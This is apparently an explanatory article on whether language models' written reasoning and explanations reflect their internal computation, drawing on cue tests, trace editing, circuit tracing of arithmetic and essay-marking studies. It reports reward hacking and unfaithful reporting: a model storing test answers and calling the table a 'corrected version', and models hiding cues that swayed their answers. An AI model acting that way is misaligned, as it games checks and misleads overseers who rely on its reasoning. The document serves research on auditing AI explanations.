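Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also relied less on written reasoning for easier sums, so an auditor should include some cases harder than a two-digit subtraction. These models are old and wrote short reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but later studies also find that reliance on written reasoning varies with difficulty.

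Zaman and Srivastava used one of these tests to judge whether explanations that had failed a cue test were faithful. They replaced the whole trace with a single "..." and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed and unfaithful if it didn't. Lanham and colleagues were more careful. They meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, and acknowledged that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning to compare with the trace. A changed answer shows that the model used the trace for something, but not necessarily for what a reader would assume.

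### Sufficiency and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) put these ideas into a more general form in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. A model can still read the question while it writes its answer, so information can reach the answer through the trace or directly from the question. They argue that if a trace is faithful, the information that matters goes through it.

The trace must be sufficient, meaning that it contains enough to determine the answer. The four steps above are sufficient for predicting 43, but "The pupil has trouble with borrowing" is not. The trace must also be necessary, meaning that the model uses it and changing it would change the answer. A perfect trace that the model does not use is sufficient but not necessary. Jia and colleagues add completeness, which requires that the question have no further effect on the answer once the trace is known. If the question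 mentioned that a colleague had predicted 43, and this influenced the model without appearing in the trace, the trace would be incomplete.

To measure sufficiency, they show the trace without the question to a different model and calculate how uncertain it is about the answer. The measure is entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible answer, and Σ means the sum over all of them. Lower entropy means a more sufficient trace. With logarithms to base 2, a reader model that gives 43 a probability of 98% and 47 a probability of 2% has an entropy of about 0.14, while one that gives each 50% has an entropy of 1.

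They measure necessity in two ways. One blocks the model's access to the trace while it answers, then measures how far the probabilities of the answers shift. The other calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token. The share of this sensitivity that comes from the trace's tokens indicates how much the answer depends on the trace. They measure completeness by applying the same two methods to the question.

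To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two open models on questions where a cue had changed the answer. Other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of its traces and that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did so in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures, but as less faithful on the measure that blocks the trace.

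This may have happened because the cue was in the question. With the trace blocked, a model could read the cue again and give the same answer, even if it had openly relied on the cue in its trace. Blocking the trace shows whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it. The successful measures also need more testing, because with only two models to rank, a useless measure would get the order right half the time.

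Jia and colleagues also tried to make traces more faithful through training. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. In the most consistent alternative, only the trace's tokens contributed directly to changes in the model's parameters. This model mentioned the guess much more often and did better when the guess was wrong.

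In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs but could cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests. The new training didn't stop the cheating, though the table of stored answers now appeared in the trace. In the published example, it is described in the traces as a "corrected version" of the program, so a reader would still have to recognise the cheating.

### Whether other models reach the same answer

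Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested something close to sufficiency by giving one model's trace to others, after another model had removed any statement of the answer. They used five open models and 100 medical calculations. Two models gave the same answer about 25% of the time without a trace and up to 66% of the time with a shared one.

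Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 45% of the calculations right with no trace, but only 24% when given a trace from a much smaller and weaker model. It must have been using the trace's contents, since it did better without them.

This is a practical test for an auditor who has a trace but can't edit it inside the original model. If other models read the trace for 71 − 38 and also predict 43, the trace conveys the method well enough to use. However, the models in this study were still given the question, and a trace can reveal the answer without stating it, as steps 3 and 4 above do by supplying both digits of 43. The test also doesn't show that the first model used its own trace, because a well-written justification for an answer it already had would lead other models to the same answer too.

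Agreement among models that read a trace also does not make the trace correct. When Pal and colleagues trained one small model further on medical calculations, agreement among the other models that read its traces rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may settle on its answer long before its trace ends. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped each trace at many points and made the model answer immediately, as in Lanham's first test. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal numbers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report whether it had committed to an answer.

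On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers and the probe often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before Gemini could tell from the text that the model had settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast was very clear for R1 and weaker for gpt-oss.

One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. Its prediction changed when R1 mentioned the difference between versions in the trace.

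Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace performative. The term is fair when a model writes that it needs to recall something it has in effect already answered. But people also check answers they feel sure of, so continuing to reason isn't always a performance. The gap shows that the text didn't indicate how settled the answer was, but it doesn't rule out that later checks could have changed the answer.

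Moments when R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were more informative. They made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses to the general-knowledge questions and 2.0% in responses where the probe was confident throughout. This supports reading them as signs of real uncertainty, although the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's confidence. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the written change of mind came before or after the internal one.

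Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much individual reasoning steps influence a model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those altered as well. If the average effect was no more than half a percentage point, they called the step decorative. On competition mathematics, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the traces of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super.

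Some of these steps may matter more than their scores suggest. Most were calculations, and a model given 11 − 8 = 4 may correct the error and continue with 3. The step would then look decorative even if the model normally used its result. Deleting steps gives better evidence. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left its accuracy largely intact, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. So a reviewer may be reading many steps that the model didn't need.

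### How an edit can mislead

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, examined how models handle mistakes inserted into their reasoning. For school mathematics problems, they started the reasoning trace with an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the model continue. In one problem, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18.

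In three smaller versions of DeepSeek R1, the trace ended with a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. The models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

An unchanged answer in the mistake test can therefore mean that the model ignored the trace, corrected it in writing, or repaired the error silently. Written corrections are easy to find, so the auditor should read what the model wrote after the mistake. Silent repair is harder to distinguish from solving the problem again from the question. When Phan and colleagues hid the question so that the models had to rely on the faulty trace, some right answers remained, which suggests that the models were not simply starting over.

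Such mismatches were rare in unedited traces. For the smallest R1 version, the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 1.9% of all problems, or about 11% of the problems where its trace was wrong. Models may treat an inserted error differently from one of their own, in which case the mistake test underestimates how much they normally rely on the trace. But the comparison is not quite fair, because models tend to make their own errors on problems they find hard, while the inserted errors also appeared in problems they could easily solve.

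*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) gives a different impression of natural errors, reporting that early errors typically carried through to the end of the trace. However, the researchers looked only at traces that led to wrong answers, so they would have missed any error that the model repaired.

Every edit also produces text that the model would not have written, so a changed answer may show only that the model performs badly on unfamiliar text. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly on two tasks when they added long rows of dots, and suggested unfamiliarity as a possible reason. As with changes to questions and essays, the auditor can compare the result with that of a harmless edit of similar size. The auditor can also let the model write several continuations of its own, as in the work on the advantage of a step.

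People can misunderstand how an answer depends on the trace, even when it clearly does. In the example with 71 − 38, the model might take the digits from steps 3 and 4 without using the statement that the pupil borrowed. Changing the digits would change the answer, so the trace would pass the mistake test, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that the model had reached its prediction by diagnosing the pupil. To check whether the model used the diagnosis, the auditor has to alter it in steps 1 and 2 and see whether the later calculations change to match.

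### Training on irrelevant traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained some models on traces that did not match the problems. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of a standard search program exploring it, and the correct path. For other models, they shuffled the traces so each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

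After training on one type of maze, models that had seen only the solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of that type. Models trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled traces solved 83.3%. On a second type of maze, with looping paths, the models trained with shuffled traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct traces. The models trained with shuffled traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, so they benefited from producing a trace even though its apparent meaning was unrelated to the problem.

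Mixing the two kinds of trace worked less well than using mostly one kind, so the researchers suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. They also rewarded the models only for correct paths. For the models with correct traces and looping mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Part of that fall may reflect a strict standard, since a single illegal move makes a whole trace invalid. A more important limit is that the shuffling happened in training, where a model that always sees irrelevant traces is likely to learn to solve the maze without using their content. The result shows that a trace can help without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that a model trained on ordinary language ignores what it writes. The researchers report similar results after further training an existing 8-billion-parameter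 language model, again on mazes.

Training also affects whether a model benefits from filler. The model in Lanham's study gained nothing from dots, but in a 2024 study from New York University, models trained to use dots could benefit from them in place of readable reasoning.

### Kambhampati, Bubeck and Mitchell

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, argues that traces need not mean what they appear to mean. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can understand it. They accept that traces improve results and leave open how, but they object to users treating a readable trace as a reason to trust the answer.

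The results from the shuffled mazes support this view, and so does the usual training method. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward a trace for accurately describing how the model reached that answer. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted such training would encourage faithful traces.

Other findings count against Kambhampati's stronger idea, also put to Quanta, that a trace is like mumbling to jog one's memory and its exact words barely matter. Lanham's model used a false figure of 20% from its reasoning and reached a new answer, and Pal's models made the same mistakes when they followed one another's traces. The content of the traces clearly affected the answers in both cases. Boppana's results also suggest that an "aha" sometimes accompanies a real change in the model, a reading that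 Kambhampati and colleagues consider unwarranted.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position. He told Quanta, when discussing the unit distance proof, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed critical results from Apple researchers as due to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

The proof shows that such models can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and the evidence from harder questions is consistent with the idea that written steps can help a model reach its answer. Bubeck is also right that results from old or small models may not apply to new ones, which is a reasonable objection to relying on Lanham's percentages or on the maze experiments.

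However, Apple's study was about reasoning models failing at certain puzzles. A newer model could solve every puzzle and still write traces that don't describe how it solved them. Zhao and colleagues found many apparently decorative steps in models as recent as Kimi K2.6. OpenAI keeps the raw traces of its leading models private, so outside researchers cannot run the same tests on them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who worked on the puzzle study by Beger and colleagues, makes more limited claims. She told Quanta that reasoning traces improve results, that they aren't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of their text can be removed. The evidence supports all three claims, though how much can be removed varies with the model and the task. Her claims are also consistent with traces being faithful on hard problems and misleading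 on easy ones.

Mitchell accepts that the process may matter little when people can verify the result. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody knows exactly which associations it relies on. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust models where checking is difficult, as it is for a school that rechecks only a few of its marks.

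## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

Researchers who have a copy of the model can examine what it computes between one token and the next and compare that with its explanation. Editing a trace only shows whether the answer depends on the written text, and a short diagnosis may come with no trace to edit.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5.

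A probe extracts information from a model's activations. Boppana and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict a model's answer. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe the effect on the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example of why researchers need both to find features inside a model and to test whether those features affect its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model they found features for Texas, which the question does not mention. Texts about Dallas often mention Texas, so these features could have been present without affecting the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.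 This showed that the answer depended on the state, although the model also used a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The same caution applies when a model marks essays. A model that has just read an essay probably has the essay's length somewhere in its activations. A probe that finds the length or the quality of the grammar doesn't show that the mark depends on either.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

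Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the same model adds 36 and 59. They trained a second system to imitate the model's internal steps using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to other features and to the answer.

They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

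This diagram describes the imitation, so the team checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, so the account is not exact. The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, Claude had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

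The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is mostly wrong as an account of how Claude reached the answer. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying step. A reviewer who checked the explanation against experts' criteria would still find no fault with it, because each step is correct, the steps lead to the answer, and schools teach this method.

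Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do sums through adjustments to its internal numbers that nobody writes down, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

A wrong answer would not always show which method the model used. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59. A model that estimated the sum at 88 instead of 92 would also get 85, the closest number to 88 that ends in 5. The sum 32 + 54 is a better test because it needs no carrying. If the model answered 76, the error could come from a poor estimate but not from a forgotten carry.

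The example is limited because Claude had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out its working. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering may well use what it has written. The researchers also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even when it worked, it captured only a small part of what the model does. The evidence that Claude used the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did no carrying anywhere.

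An explanation can also match the model's internal computation. In another of their examples, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, though the word doesn't appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, so it had used the diagnosis it gave in its explanation. This was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust models' medical answers.

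### How other models add

Before the addition study, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether smaller open models learn a general method for arithmetic or memorise answers. They concluded that the models do neither. They studied neurons, the individual units inside a layer, in four models including Meta's Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most sums right. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, so it slightly supported 158 as the answer to 226 − 68.

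The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right, partly because several other rules supported each answer.

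Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked instead at how models represent numbers. In three models, each number had a position on several circles at once, as well as on a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the position of a number *n* on a circle that repeats every *T* numbers is the angle

angle = 360° × *n* / *T*

The two circles work much like Claude's two paths, with one giving the last digit of 36 + 59 and the other giving the approximate sum. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The carry disappears because a full turn returns to the same point. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same addition ends at 95, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that a little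 noise makes the reading approximate.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then inserting the activations that their circles and line predicted for the right number. This restored most of the support for the correct answer. But they could not find the exact step that combines the angles, and they suspect the method may be one of several in use.

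The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could also be detecting one position on a circle that represents the sum's last digit.

Later work has mostly found more organisation. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one test, while the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations in the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such a swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds, so the groups are far from the whole mechanism. The main tests also left out sums that need carrying, where Claude's explanation went wrong.

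*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides an especially clear example of information that a model contains but does not use for the task. Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle but does not find the answer by moving round it. When the researchers transferred activations from "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Just 28 neurons in one layer did much of this adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

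Their method could also locate errors. Llama often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the tests on such failures, the activations still gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month. The final answer alone would not have shown which step failed.

Whether a model carries digits when it does arithmetic seems to depend on the model and its training. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes can read carries from a version of Llama 3 8B as it adds. The probes do not show that the model uses the carries, so they do not confirm an explanation that mentions carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication, that builds an explicit carry when the numbers are in a suitable format. The paper suggests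 that large general models may lack an explicit carry because their training never forced them to build one.

### Why heuristics can be reliable

A model that adds by combining an estimate with the last digit may still know how to add, because the combination can be exact. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in a given digit. So if the estimate is always within four of the true sum and the last digit is right, the answer is always right. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about the circles in Llama, which are each ambiguous alone but together identify one answer.

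The results support this for short sums. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98.0% of additions of numbers up to 99. For a teacher who wants sums checked, this accuracy matters more than whether the model carries digits.

A model that is reliable in one range may not be reliable in another. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve how a small Llama model represents the numbers it adds. The representation improved, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. A person who knows the schoolbook method can add longer numbers by continuing column by column, so an explanation that describes this method gives a false idea of where the model will fail, even if every answer so far is right. The mechanism therefore matters in practice, wherever the model falls between pattern matching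 and understanding.

### Whether marking criteria control an essay mark

In essay marking, the marking scheme plays a role similar to that of carrying in arithmetic. If a model explains a mark by referring to grammar and vocabulary, each should have its own influence on the mark. *Inside the Scorer* tested this in 25 open models with up to about 10 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The models marked 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English.

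The researchers first probed the models' activations for the human examiners' marks. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average mark. At the best layer, the average *R*² was 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. The activations clearly contained information about the quality of the longer responses, but much of it had usually faded by the final layer.

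They then tested whether six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, had separate effects on the models' marks:

1. Another model rewrote good responses so that they became worse on one criterion, such as grammar. Two trained examiners, working separately, identified the intended criterion every time.
2. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals. The result is a direction, a set of changes to the activations that stands for better grammar.
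3. As a model marked a damaged response, they added a direction to its activations and recorded the change in its expected mark.

Pushing a model towards better grammar should help most when the grammar was damaged. For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the mark by 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6, but a direction for a different criterion worked almost as well. The matching direction was better by only 0.0074 points on average, or 1.7% of its effect. Even among the most reliably measured directions, the advantage was about 8%. The seven models whose marks agreed best with the examiners' did no better than the rest.

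The researchers conclude that the criteria share one main control instead of each having its own. This would be a serious problem for explanations that divide a mark between criteria, but the experiment can't quite establish it because it measured only the overall mark. Suppose a marker scores grammar and vocabulary separately and adds the two. A response with poor grammar gets 1 for grammar and 3 for vocabulary, for a total of 4. Adding one point to either score raises the total to 5, so a marker with completely separate criteria could produce the same result.

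The researchers also removed the part that all the directions share, and the pushes then no longer raised the mark. This result is consistent with a single shared control, but it could also occur in the example with two separate scores. A more direct test would be to ask the model for a mark on each criterion and check whether the push for grammar mainly changes the grammar mark.

Other reasons for caution are that the models' marks agreed only modestly with the examiners' (a median correlation of 0.41) and that commercial marking tools use models with much more training. Human examiners are also prone to halo effects, so a shared control might partly reflect what the models learned from people. The safest conclusion is that finding a criterion inside a model does not show that the criterion has its own effect on the mark, so tests that alter the essays are still necessary.

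### Whether an explanation draws on the original computation

When a model explains an earlier answer, it runs a new computation, which may or may not use what produced the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for a connection by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Across the four models tested, the explanations mentioned the expert in 6.4% of cases for one model and at most 1.8% for the others.

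An influence that the explanation doesn't mention might still affect the model as it writes the explanation. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that identified the expert's suggested option very accurately (*R*² of 0.95), and changing the activations along it affected the explanation. This effect does not by itself show that the explanation used the expert's suggestion, because when Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, the resulting direction could not represent any particular option but still produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

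Most of the apparent evidence therefore came from disturbing the model, not from changing the information of interest. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has established that the explanations used the suggestion, not that they ignored it. One model passed one version of the test, but the real and scrambled changes to its activations differed in size. Anyone who uses an intervention to support an explanation should report this kind of scrambled comparison.

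### Training models to describe themselves

Some researchers have tried to train models to better explain how they decide. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used a task that resembles marking with weighted criteria. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary people. One person, for example, always chose between flats, weighing ceiling height, floor area and other features by set amounts. The weights were random, and the models saw only the choices.

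The researchers inferred the weights each model was using from new choices, then asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weights had not been in those examples.

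This is encouraging for anyone who wants a marking model to report how much weight it gives to organisation or spelling. But the stated weights are still far from exact. Their correlation of 0.74 with the actual weights means they account for only about 55% of the variation in them. The study also derived the actual weights from the models' choices, not their activations, so it doesn't show how the models combined the criteria.

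Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of interventions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to predict how the original version's answer would change, if at all, when the researchers replaced some activations or removed a hint from the question. A prediction counted as exact only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

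| Model making the prediction | Exact after activations replaced | Exact after hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, which fits the results of cue tests. After training, it predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour after the same kind of training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. The advantage may come partly from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains, since in another of their experiments a closely related Llama model explained the features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did.

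The training and test hints were also of the same kind. A model that has learned to report the effect of "Hint: A" may still not report that a pupil's spelling affected a mark. Li and colleagues say that people must check such self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### What an auditor can check

Most schools can't look inside the model they use, because companies rarely release their models' weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing the steps inside models with public weights. For a commercial marking tool, an auditor would have to ask the company to test the model's internals or rely on tests of its behaviour.

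Results from an open model may not carry over to the tool. Most of the models in these studies have 10 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old. Some findings recur across models. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, much like the features in Claude. But Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

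None of these studies examined a model as it diagnosed a pupil's error, but the experiment would be fairly simple with an open model. One prompt would show answers from a pupil who borrows without reducing the tens (45 for 52 − 17 and 46 for 53 − 17). Another would show answers from a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger (45 and 44). The researcher would copy activations from the second prompt into the model's run on the first, then ask for a diagnosis and a prediction for 71 − 38. If the diagnosis changed to the smaller-from-larger error and the prediction changed from 43 to 47, but scrambled activations changed neither, the diagnosis and the prediction would depend on the same information about the pupil. If only the diagnosis changed, the model would be predicting the pupil's answers in a different way from the one its explanation describes.

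## Combining the evidence into a verdict

If experts approve of a model's explanations and the model also passes a test with separating items, both results favour the claim that the model follows its stated procedure, but they should not get equal weight. An auditor can combine them using the standard method doctors use for test results of different quality.

### How much a passed check is worth

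A check is worth little if a model would probably pass it anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (chance of passing if the claim is true) / (chance of passing if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the check says nothing about the claim. In medicine, according to Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a ratio above 10 usually counts as strong evidence for a diagnosis. To use a ratio, the auditor converts the starting probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and multiplies:

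odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers they mostly couldn't work out themselves. In one of the paper's two sets of figures, people who saw the model's reasoning trace accepted 76.0% of the right answers. They judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, and half of the answers were right, so they must have accepted about 55.2% of the wrong ones. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is 76.0 / 55.2, or 1.38. For people who saw only the answer, the same calculation gives 1.14.

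If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, the odds that it is right are 1. Those odds rise to 1.38, a probability of 58%, if a reader accepts the answer after seeing the trace, and to 1.14, or 53%, if a reader accepts the bare answer. These small gains are uncertain because each ratio comes from only about 200 judgements. By a rough calculation, the 1.38 could be anything from 1.1 to 1.7, and the 1.14 could be 1, in which case a reader's acceptance of the bare answer would be no evidence that it is right.

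If a model passes a separating item 90% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a pass has a ratio of 4.5. It raises the odds from 1.38 to 6.2, a probability of 86%. A failure has a ratio of 10% / 80%, or 0.125, and lowers the odds of 1.38 to 0.17, a probability of 15%. A failure therefore changes the odds more than a pass does, and easily outweighs the reader's approval.

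The 86% only illustrates the method. The first ratio comes from non-experts judging whether answers were right, and the second is an assumption about a test of procedure. Nobody has measured the ratio for teachers who judge whether an explanation is faithful. If that ratio is 1, the reader's approval adds nothing, and the separating item alone raises the probability from 50% to 82%, only four points less than in the example.

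The starting probability matters too. Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance at first would end at 41% after the same two passes. An auditor who reports a probability should therefore state the starting value and show the result for a more sceptical reader.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying ratios assumes that the checks err independently. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) describes two signs of Down syndrome on an ultrasound scan, a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck and a missing nasal bone. Their ratios are 7.0 and 27.8, which multiply to about 194. In a group where 6% of fetuses had the condition, a ratio of 194 would raise the probability to 92.5% for a fetus with both signs. The actual ratio for both signs together was 68.8, which raised the probability to only 81%. Newman and Kohn suggest that slow development causes both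 signs in some healthy fetuses.

A rival procedure can cause the same problem in an audit. Suppose two separating items each have a ratio of 4.5. If their errors are independent, passing both raises the probability from 50% to 95%. But if the second is so similar that every model passing the first also passes the second, the probability stays at the 82% reached after the first. The teachers who played BUGGY ran into this problem, because ten subtractions with the same structure may provide little more evidence than one.

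Using several language models to judge explanations has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

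*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. This gap may exaggerate the problem. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. The sample deliberately included many questions that divided those people, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. Still, a second model's agreement that an explanation is faithful adds only weak evidence, even if the model comes from another company.

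An auditor can measure these ratios by running the checks on cases where the truth is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes a similar approach. It edits models so that the basis of an answer is known, then records how often a faithfulness test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. For a marking tool, the auditor could train one small model to credit justified steps and another to credit length, then count how often each passes the checks. Running all the checks on both models would also show which checks fail together. The ratios might not carry over to a much larger commercial model, but they would be better than a guess.

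### How many items are enough

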